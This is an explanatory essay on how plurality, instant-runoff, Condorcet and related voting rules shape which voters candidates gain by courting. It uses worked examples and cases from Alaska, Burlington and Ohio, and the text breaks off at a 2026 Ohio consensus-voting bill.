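# Condorcet methods, STAR voting and approval top-two compared with instant-runoff voting: which voters do candidates gain by courting?

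## Why the voting rule affects whom candidates try to please

A voting rule turns ballots into a winner. Two rules can pick different winners from the same voters, and most debate about them concerns which winner is the right one. Rules also differ in how much a candidate gains by winning over one voter rather than another. Some reward candidates most for pleasing the voters who already like them best, while under others a candidate can gain nearly as much by becoming a little less objectionable to people who will always prefer someone else. Reformers have proposed several rules partly because of these incentives. Condorcet methods compare the candidates two at a time. In STAR voting, voters score the candidates from 0 to 5. Of the two candidates with the highest totals, the one scored higher on more ballots wins. In approval top-two, voters approve as many candidates as they like, and the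 two most approved meet in a runoff.

These proposals compete with three rules already in wide use. In plurality voting, also called first past the post, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. There is no minimum share. In a four-way contest a party can win with as little as 26 or 30 percent, as the political scientist Donald Horowitz noted in *Electoral Systems* (2003), and such a party has little need to broaden its support. Plurality top-two adds a second round: voters name one candidate, and the two with the most votes meet in a runoff. (Many places skip the runoff if someone already has a majority.)

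Instant-runoff voting (IRV) uses a single ranked ballot for several rounds of counting. Each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes and transfers those ballots to their next remaining choice, until one candidate is left. Americans usually call it ranked-choice voting and Australians call it preferential voting, while "the alternative vote" is the term in most academic writing. Australia elects its House of Representatives this way, and the U.S. states of Maine and Alaska have adopted it.

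The law professor Edward Foley and the economist Eric Maskin, who campaign for Condorcet methods, use a small invented electorate to show what these rules can miss. In Foley and Maskin (2025), *Condorcet Voting*, three candidates face voters with these rankings:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Red | Purple | Blue |
| 25% | Purple | Red | Blue |
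| 30% | Blue | Purple | Red |

If everyone votes for their first choice, Red wins under plurality with 45 percent, although 55 percent of voters prefer Purple to Red. Plurality top-two and IRV also elect Red, because Purple has the fewest first choices and is eliminated before the final round.

### Head-to-head contests and the median voter

A head-to-head contest asks only which of two candidates more voters prefer. The rankings in the table contain enough information to settle all three contests without another election. Purple beats Red by 55 to 45, since Blue's supporters side with Purple. Purple beats Blue by 70 to 30, this time with the help of Red's supporters. Red also beats Blue by 70 to 30. A candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head, as Purple does, is the Condorcet winner, a term that honours the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician who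 studied such comparisons. A Condorcet method is any rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. (Sometimes there is none, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.)

Purple's position between the other two candidates matters. Political scientists often use a spatial model, which places voters and candidates on one or more issue scales and assumes that voters prefer nearer candidates. The simplest version has one scale, from left to right. Preferences on such a scale are usually "single-peaked", meaning that each voter has a favourite and likes other candidates less the further they lie from that favourite in either direction. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that if all voters have single-peaked preferences, a Condorcet winner always exists and is the favourite of the median voter, the one in the exact middle of the electorate.

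To prove this, let X be the median voter's favourite and Y any rival to the right of X. Everyone whose favourite is X or someone to the left of X prefers X to Y, and by the definition of the median those voters make up more than half. So X beats Y. The same argument applies to any rival on the left. In the example, the order from left to right is Blue, Purple, Red. Counting from the Blue end, the first 30 percent of voters favour Blue and the next 25 percent favour Purple, so the median voter favours Purple.

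Black's theorem concerns who would win the head-to-head contests. The prediction that candidates will move to the middle under plurality is a separate claim, which Anthony Downs made famous in 1957. Foley and Maskin observe that this tendency has weakened as American parties have polarised.

The same electorate also shows how a voting rule affects campaigning. Suppose Purple offends Blue's supporters so badly that they all move Red up to second place and Purple down to third. The plurality count stays at 45, 25 and 30, but Purple goes from beating Red 55 to 45 to losing 75 to 25. Purple would lose the lead if just over one in six of Blue's supporters switched, because each switch takes a vote from Purple and gives it to Red. Purple can therefore ignore these voters under plurality unless they might rank Purple first, but under a Condorcet method their second and third choices decide the election.

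### Elections in divided societies

Researchers who study countries split by ethnicity, religion or language have argued for decades over whether to choose an electoral system for its effect on whom candidates try to please. In such countries, Horowitz wrote in *Ethnic Power Sharing* (2014), people tend to vote for their own group's party, and a party with majority support can dominate the minorities more or less permanently. Horowitz's answer, which he set out in the 1980s and the political scientist Benjamin Reilly has since developed, is called centripetalism. It keeps majority rule but tries to give politicians an electoral reason to seek votes outside their own group.

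The mechanism works only when a candidate needs half the votes to win and cannot get them from one community. The remaining votes must come from another community, most of whose members will give their first choice to one of their own. Under IRV they may still rank this candidate second, but they will want something in return, typically a softer position on whatever divides the groups. Horowitz calls this exchange vote pooling. Moderates on each side appeal "at the margin" for the other side's votes and form a coalition before the election that can withstand competition from more extreme parties that each represent a single group.

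Reilly, in *The Global Spread of Preferential Voting*, uses game-theory terms to contrast preferential voting with plurality. Under plurality, a vote for a rival is a vote lost. Under preferential voting, that vote may later transfer to the candidate as a second preference, so rivals have a reason to negotiate, first over electoral tactics and then possibly over policy. Reilly considers this the most important attribute of preferential voting, but finds the record outside Papua New Guinea mixed. Fraenkel and Grofman (2007), in *The merits of Neo-Downsian modeling of the alternative vote*, go further and argue that Horowitz greatly exaggerates the worldwide evidence that the rule produces moderation.

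Malaysia, Horowitz's favourite illustration, used plurality rather than IRV. In the 1950s, before independence, Malay, Chinese and Indian parties formed an electoral alliance. Many constituencies were mixed, the alliance faced more extreme Malay and non-Malay parties on either side, and pooling votes across communities was a winning strategy. Successive boundary changes later packed Chinese voters into large districts of their own, where their votes elected fewer members, and the balance within the coalition shifted towards the Malays. The case supports the idea that politicians court the voters they need, but it also suggests that the voting rule only partly determines which voters those are. Horowitz warns against expecting more than incremental change from a new electoral system.

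The main rival theory, political scientist Arend Lijphart's consociationalism, relies on sharing power after the election. Bogaards's *Consociationalism and Centripetalism* lists its four requirements: a grand coalition of the communities' leaders, proportional division of offices and resources, autonomy for each group, and mutual vetoes over vital interests. Lijphart's *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies* (2004) accordingly recommends proportional representation and a constitution that requires power-sharing in the cabinet. On this view, it matters less whether candidates please voters outside their own group, because every group will have its own representatives in government.

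Horowitz argues that vetoes tend to deadlock government on the questions the agreement was meant to settle, but concedes that centripetal coalitions can decay, as Malaysia's did, once the majority no longer needs its partners. Bogaards doubts that countries must choose between the two systems and counts Malaysia as an example of both. Horowitz replies that Malaysia never had a minority veto or proportionality and so was never consociational. Evidence about which voters candidates gain by courting bears on whether a rule gives politicians the incentives that centripetalists want, but not on whether bargaining after the election would work better.

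### Moderates and committed opponents

Horowitz and Reilly write mostly about the reward for moderation, but "moderation" can mean two rather different kinds of campaign. Cross-cutting appeal, which is any effort to win support outside one's base, may target voters near the political centre, who could plausibly support either side, or opposed voters, who like the candidate least. Ogren (2023) separates the two in *Candidate Incentive Distributions*, a simulation study of which voters matter to candidates under different rules, and argues that earlier research concentrated on appeals to the centre.

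The distinction matters most where few voters are moderate. Reilly's argument that swapping preferences promotes centrist politics rests on the assumption that opinion follows a bell curve, with most voters in the middle and extremists at either end, and Reilly elsewhere names a core of moderates as a key condition for success. A society with two hostile communities may have few moderates. If so, and if moderates are the only outsiders worth courting, candidates have little reason to seek votes beyond their own side.

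The Red, Purple and Blue electorate can also describe a society of that sort. Suppose Red and Purple are the hardliner and the conciliator of a community with 70 percent of the voters, and Blue belongs to the other community, with 30 percent. Everyone ranks their own community's candidates above the other's, so no voter is a moderate in the sense of being open to either side. But the Blue voters still prefer one of Red and Purple to the other, and that preference decides a head-to-head contest between the two. Red would therefore have a reason to soften too, since Red would beat Purple if just over a sixth of the Blue voters came to see Red as the lesser evil. Ogren concludes from similar reasoning and from the simulations that a moderate core "may not be strictly necessary" under rules that give opposed voters enough weight. This is a prediction about incentives, and it assumes that some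 opposed voters are persuadable. In a bitter enough conflict, they may regard all the other side's candidates as equally bad.

Whether an incentive to please a given group is good for social peace depends on who is in the group. If a candidate is well away from the centre, courting their keenest supporters is likely to push them towards confrontation, while courting the voters most opposed to them, who are largely extremists of the other side, is likely to push them towards compromise. The effect of courting the people in between is harder to classify. In Papua New Guinea, where more than half the winners in 1997 had under 20 percent of the vote, a voter who likes a candidate only slightly more than average may well belong to another community, so courting that voter probably calms things. In Fiji, which has two main ethnic groups, the friendlier half of the electorate will consist mostly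 of the candidate's own group, and an ethnic appeal may be the best way to win it. Ogren is also cautious about the United States, citing work by Lee Drutman according to which many Americans who describe themselves as moderates or independents hold more extreme views than party loyalists. Courting them need not bring the parties closer together.

### What one persuaded voter is worth

A three-candidate example from Ogren separates the effect of the voting rule from these questions about society. Candidate B has time to win over only one of two voters. The first ranks the candidates A, B, C, and might come to prefer B to A. The second ranks them C, A, B and is firmly attached to C, but might also come to prefer B to A, which would change the ballot to C, B, A. In both cases B must overtake A in one voter's opinion, but this would change the top of the first voter's ranking and the bottom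 of the second's.

Under plurality, winning over the first voter adds a vote to B's total and takes one from A's. The second voter will vote for C whatever B does, so B loses nothing by ignoring or even insulting C's supporters.

Under IRV, the second voter can help B only if C is eliminated first. Until then, the ballot counts for C, and its ranking of A and B has no effect. Once C is out, the change from C, A, B to C, B, A gives B one more vote in the final against A and A one fewer. The first voter would be worth just as much in that final, but would also add to B's first choices in the opening round, which may save B from elimination. B therefore has a reason to court C's supporters and a stronger reason to court A's.

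Under a Condorcet method, B gains equally from persuading either voter to prefer B to A, whether that voter considers A and B the two best candidates or the two worst. Either voter, if persuaded, adds a vote for B in the contest between B and A and takes one from A. No other contest changes, because the first voter still prefers B to C, the second still prefers C to B, and neither has changed their preference between A and C.

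In the example, B can change either voter's mind with the same effort, but a real opponent may be much harder to persuade than a lukewarm supporter, even if persuading either would help B equally. Candidates also need money, volunteers and press attention. Ogren expects these needs to vary little between voting rules, and thinks that accounting for them would give candidates more reason to court their most supportive voters under every rule, because those voters are the most likely to donate and volunteer.

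## Instant-runoff voting: when lower rankings count and when they do not

In the Red, Purple and Blue electorate, no candidate has a majority of first choices. Red has 45 percent, Blue 30 and Purple 25, so Purple drops out. All of Purple's supporters ranked Red second, so their ballots move to Red, who wins the second round by 70 percent to 30.

Only the second choices of Purple's supporters counted. The other three-quarters of voters all ranked Purple second, but their ballots stayed with Red or Blue to the end, so those second places did not help Purple. Purple came last even though every voter ranked Purple first or second.

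A few more first-place rankings would have let Purple win. If there are 100 voters and three of Blue's supporters move Purple up to first place, Purple leads Blue by 28 to 27, and Blue drops out. Blue's 27 remaining ballots then pass to Purple, who beats Red by 55 to 45. Purple would need six new supporters if they came from Red instead, because Blue's total would stay at 30.

Red wins the original election without courting any Blue voters. All 30 of them rank Red last, and Red could insult them and still win, as long as fewer than three responded by putting Purple first. This pattern is called a centre squeeze, in which a broadly acceptable middle candidate is eliminated for lack of first choices despite being able to beat each rival head-to-head. IRV ignores a voter's second choice until the first has been eliminated, so the second choices worth seeking are those of voters whose favourites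 will be eliminated.

### Why IRV still favours moderates more than plurality does

Red would also have won under plurality, and IRV's advocates usually compare it with plurality rather than with a Condorcet method. *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2023) proves a theorem that supports them in that comparison. In its model, voters are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1. If at least one candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the IRV winner comes from that range, however many others run. The paper calls such a range an exclusion zone, because a candidate inside it prevents anyone outside it from winning. If nobody stands in the zone, the candidate nearest the centre wins.

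The proof starts from the point at which only one candidate inside the zone, X, remains, with rivals still on both sides. The nearest rivals stand below 1/6 and above 5/6, so the gap between them is wider than 2/3. X gets the votes from half of that gap, which is more than a third of the electorate. Since at least three candidates remain, another candidate must have less than a third, so X cannot be last. The same argument applies in each later round until no rivals remain on one side. X then has a majority because it is nearer the centre than every remaining rival.

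Plurality gives moderates no such protection. If candidates stand at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, they get 45, 40 and 15 percent of the vote respectively, and plurality elects the candidate at 0.1 because the other two split the voters on their side. Under IRV the candidate at 0.9 drops out, and the one at 0.8, who is inside the zone, wins by 55 to 45. Tomlinson and colleagues show that under plurality, adding enough rivals in the right places can make any candidate win except one at the very end of the scale. They also calculate that when three candidates take random positions, the variance of the winner's position is about 47 percent higher under plurality than under IRV.

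IRV does not always have this advantage over plurality. With up to four candidates and a symmetric electorate, the IRV winner is never more extreme than the plurality winner, but with five it can be. If the candidates stand at 0.01, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the centre candidate wins under plurality with 30 percent. Under IRV, the two at the ends are eliminated first, their votes raise the candidates at 0.2 and 0.8 to 35 percent each, and the centre candidate is eliminated next.

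A single left-right scale is also a strong assumption, since voters may care about two or more issues. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2026) proves that when voters are spread evenly over a square, or over a box with more dimensions, IRV has no exclusion zone smaller than the whole space. The proof uses a chain of elections. In the first, a candidate at the exact centre loses to someone further out. Each winner then loses the next election, until a candidate wins from a corner, the weakest position in head-to-head contests. Any exclusion zone would have to contain every winner in the chain, and therefore the whole space.

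This shows only that IRV can elect people from the corners with some line-up of candidates, not that it often does. Less regular electorates can still have a zone, though it does not always favour moderates. Tomlinson and colleagues construct an example in which two camps stand far apart on one issue and the larger has about 60 percent of the voters. The zone includes the far end of the larger camp but not the far end of the smaller one.

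### Bracketing the candidate in the middle

Even on a single scale, the exclusion zone covers two-thirds of the electorate, and candidates inside it can squeeze one another. Suppose voters are again evenly spread, with one candidate at the median and two others at the 17th and 83rd percentiles. The outer two get 33.5 percent each and the middle one 33 percent. The middle candidate drops out, despite being able to beat either of the others head-to-head by about two to one. Moving the outer two further in only makes this easier. (With a bell-shaped electorate they have to start further in, at roughly the 19th and 81st percentiles, because more voters live in the middle.)

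This is called bracketing, and it can happen even if the candidates do not coordinate. Suppose B stands at the median and A some way to the left. If no one else runs, B wins. Then C enters on the right, slightly closer to the median than A, and first choices split into about 34 percent for A, 32 for B and 34 for C. B is eliminated, and C beats A in the final round because C is closer to the median. A fourth candidate to the right of C could keep B from being eliminated by taking first choices from C, but would not win and so has little reason to take that position. Simulations in which candidates choose their own positions suggest that bracketing would be common.

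Polarisation makes it even harder for centrist candidates to win. Suppose a third of voters are below 0.2 on the scale and another third are above 0.8. If at least one candidate is at 0.4 or further left and another is at 0.6 or further right, no candidate between 0.4 and 0.6 can win under IRV. The last remaining candidate on each outer side gets more than a third of the vote, which leaves less than a third for the middle. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs in any symmetric electorate with more than a third of its voters in each outer quarter of the scale.

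Foley and Maskin think many American states are now too polarised for moderates to win under IRV. They argue that most Republican voters prefer their party's nominee to a more moderate Republican, and most Democrats prefer the Democrat, so the moderate gets too few first choices. They do not try to determine whether any state has reached the threshold in the theorem.

### Alaska in 2022 and Burlington in 2009

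Alaska held its first IRV election in August 2022, to fill the U.S. House seat left vacant by Don Young's death. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat; Sarah Palin, the Republican former governor; and Nick Begich, a less extreme Republican. The table gives the ballot counts from Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, as shares of all ballots for the three candidates.

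| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 25.1% | 2.5% | – | 12.6% | 40.2% |
| Palin | 18.1% | – | 1.9% | 11.3% | 31.3% |
| Begich | – | 14.3% | 8.2% | 6.0% | 28.5% |

Begich had the fewest first choices and was eliminated. Half of Begich's supporters had ranked Palin second, 29 percent Peltola, and the rest neither. Peltola won the final by 91,266 votes to 86,026. Yet the ballots show that Begich would have beaten Peltola head-to-head by 87,859 to 79,451, and Palin by a much wider margin. More than 47,000 of Peltola's supporters ranked Begich second, but those rankings never counted because Peltola was never eliminated. About 2,600 of Palin's supporters could have kept Begich in for the final by ranking him first.

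How much Peltola could gain from a rival's supporter depended on which rival the voter favoured. She would have lost to Palin without the second choices she received from Begich's supporters. Second choices from Palin's supporters were not counted, since Palin reached the final round. First choices from Palin's supporters could even have made Peltola lose. Graham-Squire and McCune calculate that if 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated instead of Begich, and Begich would have beaten Peltola. Such reversals need a close three-way race, and a campaign could hardly plan for them.

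Since that result, Alaskans have voted twice to keep the system. In the more recent vote, in November 2026, an unofficial count had 53.5 percent against repeal, according to Percival (2026), in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*.

When Graham-Squire and McCune wrote, they knew of only one other American IRV election in which the Condorcet winner had lost, the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. The Democrat, Andy Montroll, would have beaten both main rivals head-to-head, but he had fewer first choices than either and was eliminated. Bob Kiss, a Progressive, then beat the Republican, Kurt Wright. *Don't Let this 'Voting Theorist' Curb Your Electoral Reform Momentum* (2017), a defence of IRV by the Pacific Northwest think tank Sightline, accepts that Montroll was the Condorcet winner and that the 17 percent of voters who liked Wright best and Kiss least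 could have kept Kiss out by ranking Montroll first.

Sightline does not regard this as a serious failure. The spoiler most people worry about is a minor candidate who splits the vote with a similar major one, and IRV deals with that case by transferring the minor candidate's votes. In Burlington the supposed spoiler was a Republican, and a left-leaning city still got a left-leaning mayor. The Alaska result is harder to defend on these grounds, because Palin and Begich belonged to the same party, nearly 60 percent of voters ranked one of them first, and Begich would have won if Palin had not run.

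### First-choice support and later-no-harm

The best defence of the squeeze is that a winner should have some voters who strongly support them. *Ranked choice voting lowers polarization in politics* (2024), published by FairVote, which campaigns for IRV, describes the winners as candidates with both deep and broad support. First choices keep a candidate in the count, and transfers from eliminated candidates' supporters then build a majority. If two candidates each have 49 percent of first choices and a third has 2 percent, the third may well be the Condorcet winner, as everyone's second choice, but would take office with hardly any committed supporters.

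Volić (2025), in *Ranked choice voting outperforms the winner-take-all system*, uses a similar standard to compare voting rules. "Strong" candidates are those with many first choices as well as broad support, and ranked-choice voting picked them up to 18 times as often as plurality did. This is good evidence against plurality, but it cannot settle the argument with supporters of Condorcet methods, who dispute that first choices should carry extra weight.

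Condorcet supporters reply that first choices depend heavily on who else is running. Foley and Maskin change the running example so that Blue's 30 percent rank Purple first, Red second and Blue last. Purple now has 55 percent of first choices and wins under any of these rules. Yet no voter has changed their mind about Purple and Red, only about Blue, who would have lost either way. On this view, Purple got 25 percent in the original election because there was a rival on each side, and that figure is a poor measure of Purple's support against Red alone. The 2 percent candidate is a harder case for Condorcet supporters, and whether it matters depends on how much one values enthusiasm over acceptability.

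IRV's defenders also point to a property called later-no-harm, which means that ranking a second choice can never hurt your first. The count uses the second choice only after the first has been eliminated. Candidates can therefore endorse one another and tell their supporters whom to rank second, at no risk to themselves. Approval and STAR voting lack this property, because support for a second favourite may help that candidate overtake the first. Sightline expects campaigns under those rules to tell their supporters to withhold support from other candidates. It adds that IRV can never elect a candidate who would lose to every rival head-to-head, since the winner has to beat another candidate in the final round.

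New York's 2025 Democratic primary for mayor suggests that candidates respond to the chance of winning lower rankings. R Street's *NYC and RCV* argues that the ranked ballot encouraged Zohran Mamdani to reach beyond his core supporters and build a coalition, but that it affected how he won and not the outcome.

Later-no-harm has drawbacks, however, including the squeeze. Because a second choice has no effect while the first is still in the race, it cannot save a compromise candidate from elimination. Blue's supporters can safely rank Purple second, but this does not help stop Red, whom they like least. The freedom to endorse is limited in the same way. Red and Blue both have good reason to court Purple's supporters, whose ballots will transfer. Neither has much reason to seek second choices from the other's supporters, who are the voters most opposed to them.

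### When IRV strengthens the pull of the base

So far we have assumed that all voters turn out and rank every candidate. In practice a candidate also has to get supporters to the polls, and Buisseret and Prato (2022), in *Politics Transformed?*, show that this need can reverse the usual prediction about IRV. In their model a majority of voters prefer both A and B to a third candidate, C, but C has the largest base. Within the majority, some voters belong to A's base, some belong to B's base, which is no larger, and the rest are moderates who could favour either. A and B each choose between a platform that pleases their base and one that pleases the moderates. People vote only if they like some candidate enough, and they rank a second candidate only if they like that one enough too.

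Under plurality, A and B each have to beat C on first choices alone, and neither can do it without the moderates. Given that, each gains most by raising turnout in the larger of two groups, their own base and the moderates, so each appeals to their base only if it outnumbers the moderates.

Under IRV, A must first get more first choices than B, and then beat C with first and second choices combined. The second step rewards moderation, since a centrist platform always wins the most first and second choices combined, but the first step may not. Suppose the majority has 1,000 voters, with 430 in A's base, 120 in B's and 450 moderates. The moderates outnumber A's base, so under plurality A would court them. Now suppose that 70 percent of each base votes but only 40 percent of the moderates do. A gets 301 votes from the base alone, while B gets at most 264, even with every moderate who turns out.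 A can therefore outlast B without any first choices from the moderates, and still collect some of their second choices against C. Because A can expect those second choices, A loses less by neglecting the moderates.

IRV never weakens the incentive to moderate for B, the candidate with the smaller base, and sometimes strengthens it. It strengthens A's incentive only if B's base is large enough to make the contest between them close. Otherwise, A has more reason to appeal to the base than under plurality. That outcome is more likely when partisan loyalties are strong and when voters are not very engaged. Buisseret and Prato note that these are the conditions in which reformers most want IRV.

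Alaska's election roughly fit this model, with Palin as A, Begich as B and Peltola as C. Palin outlasted Begich but then won too few of his supporters to beat Peltola. Many of them preferred Peltola, which cannot happen in the model, where the whole majority likes C least. When voters can cross over like this, a candidate who neglects the moderates takes a bigger risk than A does in the model.

Buisseret and Prato called the 2022 draft preliminary, but the abstract of their 2023 paper, *Electoral Competition, Turnout, and Ranked Choice Voting*, keeps the main result. Buisseret's talk on the same work, *Politics transformed?*, extends the result to voters divided by ethnicity, geography or culture, the setting for which Horowitz recommended preferential voting. By contrast, *When Does Ranked-Choice Voting Reduce Polarization?* simulates candidates who shift position to gain votes in ethnically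 divided societies, and finds that IRV may reduce ideological polarisation more than plurality does. The two models differ over appeals to moderates and the base. Buisseret and Prato assume that C's supporters vote only for C, so A and B could not gain from courting these committed opponents under IRV or plurality.

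## Condorcet methods: counting every head-to-head contest

A Condorcet method can use the same ranked ballots as IRV, but every ranking counts from the start. A ballot ranked Blue, Purple, Red counts as one vote for Blue over Purple, one for Blue over Red and one for Purple over Red. The table below adds up these votes for the running example, assuming 100 voters. Each row shows how many voters prefer that candidate to each rival.

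| | Against Red | Against Purple | Against Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 45 | 70 |
| Purple | 55 | – | 70 |
| Blue | 30 | 30 | – |

Purple is the only candidate with more than 50 votes in every contest, so Purple wins. Nobody drops out and no votes transfer. Each polling place can make its own table, and officials only have to add them together.

Red already beats Blue, so Red only has to beat Purple to win. Red trails Purple by 55 to 45 and needs six more voters to prefer Red to Purple. A Purple supporter who switches to Red, Purple, Blue counts as one of the six, and so does a Blue supporter who moves Red from third place to second, because the table records only which of two candidates each voter ranked higher.

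Red's own supporters already prefer Red to both rivals. Pleasing them more can help only by getting more of them to vote, and Red would need 11 extra supporters at the polls to overturn Purple's lead. Six converts would be enough, because each one also takes a vote from Purple.

A low ranking helps a candidate only if it changes the result of a head-to-head contest. Purple leads Blue by 40 votes and Red by only 10. Purple could therefore offend 19 of Red's supporters into ranking Blue second and still beat Blue by 51 to 49, but would lose the election if six of Blue's supporters ranked Red second. In a larger field, a candidate who climbs from fifth place to third on someone's ballot gains a vote against each of the two rivals overtaken, but those votes make no difference if both rivals were losing heavily anyway.

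### When voters do not fit on one line

Black's theorem guarantees a Condorcet winner if all voters have single-peaked preferences on the same scale. With only three candidates there is a shorter proof than the general one, and it makes clear what the guarantee depends on:

1. Nobody ranks the middle candidate last. Voters who favour the left candidate like the right one least, and the reverse.
2. If the middle candidate beats both of the others, there is a Condorcet winner.
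3. If not, then (leaving ties aside) a majority prefers one of the outer candidates, say the left one, to the middle one. Since none of these voters ranks the middle candidate last, all of them must rank the left candidate first.
4. The left candidate is therefore the first choice of a majority, and beats both of the others.

The argument fails if too many voters rank the middle candidate last, but it holds if only a few do. In Alaska's 2022 special election, between 4 and 5 percent of ballots placed Begich below both Palin and Peltola, and Begich was still the Condorcet winner.

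A second political issue can cause more trouble, because voters' positions then form a map rather than a line, and there may be no candidate in the middle. Suppose three equal groups of voters live at the corners of a triangle with equal sides. Going clockwise, one candidate stands a third of the way along each side. Each group likes the candidate just ahead of it best, the one just behind it second, and the one on the opposite side least. Each candidate is the last choice of a third of the voters and loses to one of the others by two to one.

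### Cycles and how to settle them

Such a result is called a cycle. Foley and Maskin give an example with slightly unequal groups:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | X | Y | Z |
| 34% | Y | Z | X |
| 31% | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y by 66 to 34, Y beats Z by 69 to 31, and Z beats X by 65 to 35. Whoever wins, about two-thirds of voters prefer the same rival. Every Condorcet method therefore needs a completion rule to pick a winner when there is such a cycle.

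Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. Here each candidate loses one contest, X by 30 points, Y by 32 and Z by 38, so X wins.

Baldwin's method, which Foley and Maskin call total vote runoff, relies on a points system named after Condorcet's rival Jean-Charles Borda. With three candidates, a first place is worth three points, a second place two and a third place one. The method removes the candidate with the fewest points and repeats the process until one of those remaining beats all the others. Per 100 voters, X gets 201 points, Y 203 and Z 196, so Z is removed and X then beats Y. Black's own method would elect Y instead, because it chooses the candidate with the most points whenever there is a cycle.

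Two other well-known rules also elect X. Ranked pairs accepts the majorities one by one, from the largest to the smallest, and skips any that would complete a cycle. Schulze's method rates each chain of victories from one candidate to another by its narrowest victory, and elects the candidate who has the stronger chain against every rival. With three candidates and complete rankings, both rules effectively ignore the narrowest majority in the cycle, as minimax does. With more candidates, their winners can differ from minimax's.

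Even in this cycle, a candidate can gain by moving up in voters' lower rankings. Under minimax, Y would win if two voters in every 100 changed from preferring X to preferring Y, because Y's defeat by X would shrink to 28 points, less than X's defeat by Z. Under Baldwin's method, Y would need six such voters in every 100. X's score would then fall below Z's, so X would be eliminated and Y would face Z. Under either rule, these voters could come from the first group, who rank X first and Y second, or from the third, who rank X second and Y third.

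Because cycles have been rare in practice, Foley and Maskin think the choice of completion rule is crucial only as a defence against "burying", in which voters insincerely rank a strong rival last.

### Majority will, compromise and minor candidates

Foley and Maskin base their case for Condorcet voting on three principles. The first is that the will of the majority should prevail. If a voting rule elects someone other than the Condorcet winner, by definition a majority would have preferred the Condorcet winner to the person elected. In *The Real Preference of Voters*, Foley (2025) claims that James Madison, the main author of the U.S. Constitution, came to accept Condorcet's principles in 1823.

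The logic is hard to fault, but Condorcet methods count a weak preference the same as a strong one. Purple beats Red by 55 to 45 even if the 55 hardly care which wins and the 45 care a great deal. Foley and Maskin acknowledge that Borda's points system takes more account of intensity, but object that voters can manipulate it by ranking their favourite's closest rival lower than they truly prefer.

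The second principle is that a compromise is better than either of two opposing extremes. When voters' views fit on a single scale, a Condorcet method follows this principle by electing the median voter's favourite. How much of a compromise that is depends on where the median voter stands. In a country where one community has 70 percent of the voters, the median voter belongs to that community, and the Condorcet winner will probably be its most conciliatory candidate rather than someone neutral between the communities.

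The third is independence from minor candidates. A contest between Purple and Red should not depend on what voters think of Blue, who would lose to either. Condorcet methods satisfy this as long as there is a Condorcet winner, and Foley and Maskin limit the claim to that case. They can fail it in a cycle. In the example above, Minimax elects X, but if Y, one of the losers, had not run, Z would have beaten X by 65 to 35.

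Atkinson and Ganz, in *Robust Electoral Competition* (2024), also consider who runs, comparing the two main parties to neighbouring pizza shops. Two shops can be enough to keep prices down, but if one stops competing, the other can raise its prices too, and customers then depend on a third shop being able to open. When both parties neglect the median voter, a moderate outsider likewise needs a realistic chance of winning. Plurality and IRV often deny outsiders that chance because they have too few first choices. Under a Condorcet method, an outsider preferred to each party's nominee would win, so the parties have a reason to stay near the middle even if no such candidate is running.

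### The top-three plan

Foley and Maskin set out a practical version of the reform in Project Syndicate's *How to Depolarize American Politics* (2024), which the Khaleej Times reprinted. All candidates, whatever their party, would compete in one primary, in which each voter has a single vote. The top three would go on to the general election, where voters would choose between the candidates in each pair (A and B, A and C, B and C) instead of ranking all three. A candidate who won both contests would be elected. If each candidate won one, the winner would be the one who lost by the smallest margin, a rule known as minimax.

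Foley and Maskin's (2025) main example is Ohio's 2022 Senate election, in which the Republican J.D. Vance, endorsed by Donald Trump, beat the Democrat Tim Ryan. The incumbent, the traditional Republican Rob Portman, had chosen not to run. Foley and Maskin make what they call an educated guess that a three-way race would have given Vance 46 percent of first choices, Ryan 38 and Portman 16. Portman would have been eliminated first under IRV. Yet he would have beaten Vance by 54 to 46 with help from Ryan's supporters, and Ryan by 60 to 40 with help from Vance's.

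On these invented figures, Vance would have beaten Portman under the plan if just over four in every 100 voters had switched from preferring Portman to preferring him. He could have found them by persuading about one in nine of Ryan's supporters that he was less bad than Portman. In the actual election, as under IRV, that message would have helped him only if it persuaded Ryan's supporters to switch to him altogether.

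Foley's article *How Consensus Choice Voting Could Strengthen U.S. Democracy* (Harvard ALI Social Impact Review, 2026) applies the argument to that year's Senate race in Texas. The Republican incumbent, John Cornyn, faced a primary challenge from Ken Paxton on his right. Foley writes that Cornyn moved sharply to the right during the primary, for instance on ending the filibuster to pass an election bill. If Cornyn had needed only to show in November that most Texans preferred him to Paxton and to the Democrat, James Talarico, he could have kept his earlier positions.

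However, much of that pressure came from the party primary, and an open primary followed by IRV would also remove it. The pairwise count instead protects moderates who reach the final from being eliminated for lack of first-choice support.

The primary is the plan's weak point because it still depends on first choices. Only a candidate with more than a quarter of the vote is sure of a place in the top three. If a second Trump-backed Republican had split Vance's 46 percent evenly with him, Portman would have finished fourth with his 16 percent. Candidates therefore still need their own base to reach the final, where voters outside that base decide the winner. In a 2026 article, Foley would allow three to five finalists, depending on how a state weighs choice against complexity. With five finalists, each voter would have ten pairs to compare.

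### Ohio's consensus-choice bill

In April 2026 Louis Blessing, a Republican state senator, introduced a bill in Ohio that closely follows the plan. The state had just banned ranked-choice voting. Such bans have spread quickly, and Indiana's, in early 2026, was the nineteenth (Ballotpedia, *Indiana becomes the 19th state to ban ranked choice voting*, 2026). Blessing had voted for Ohio's ban, but he argued that the problems ranked-choice voting was meant to solve are real, and that candidates appeal to their bases because winning the primary usually means winning the seat (Ohio Senate, *Blessing Introduces Bill Establishing a Consensus Voting System in Ohio*, 2026). Voters would not rank candidates on his "consensus" ballot.

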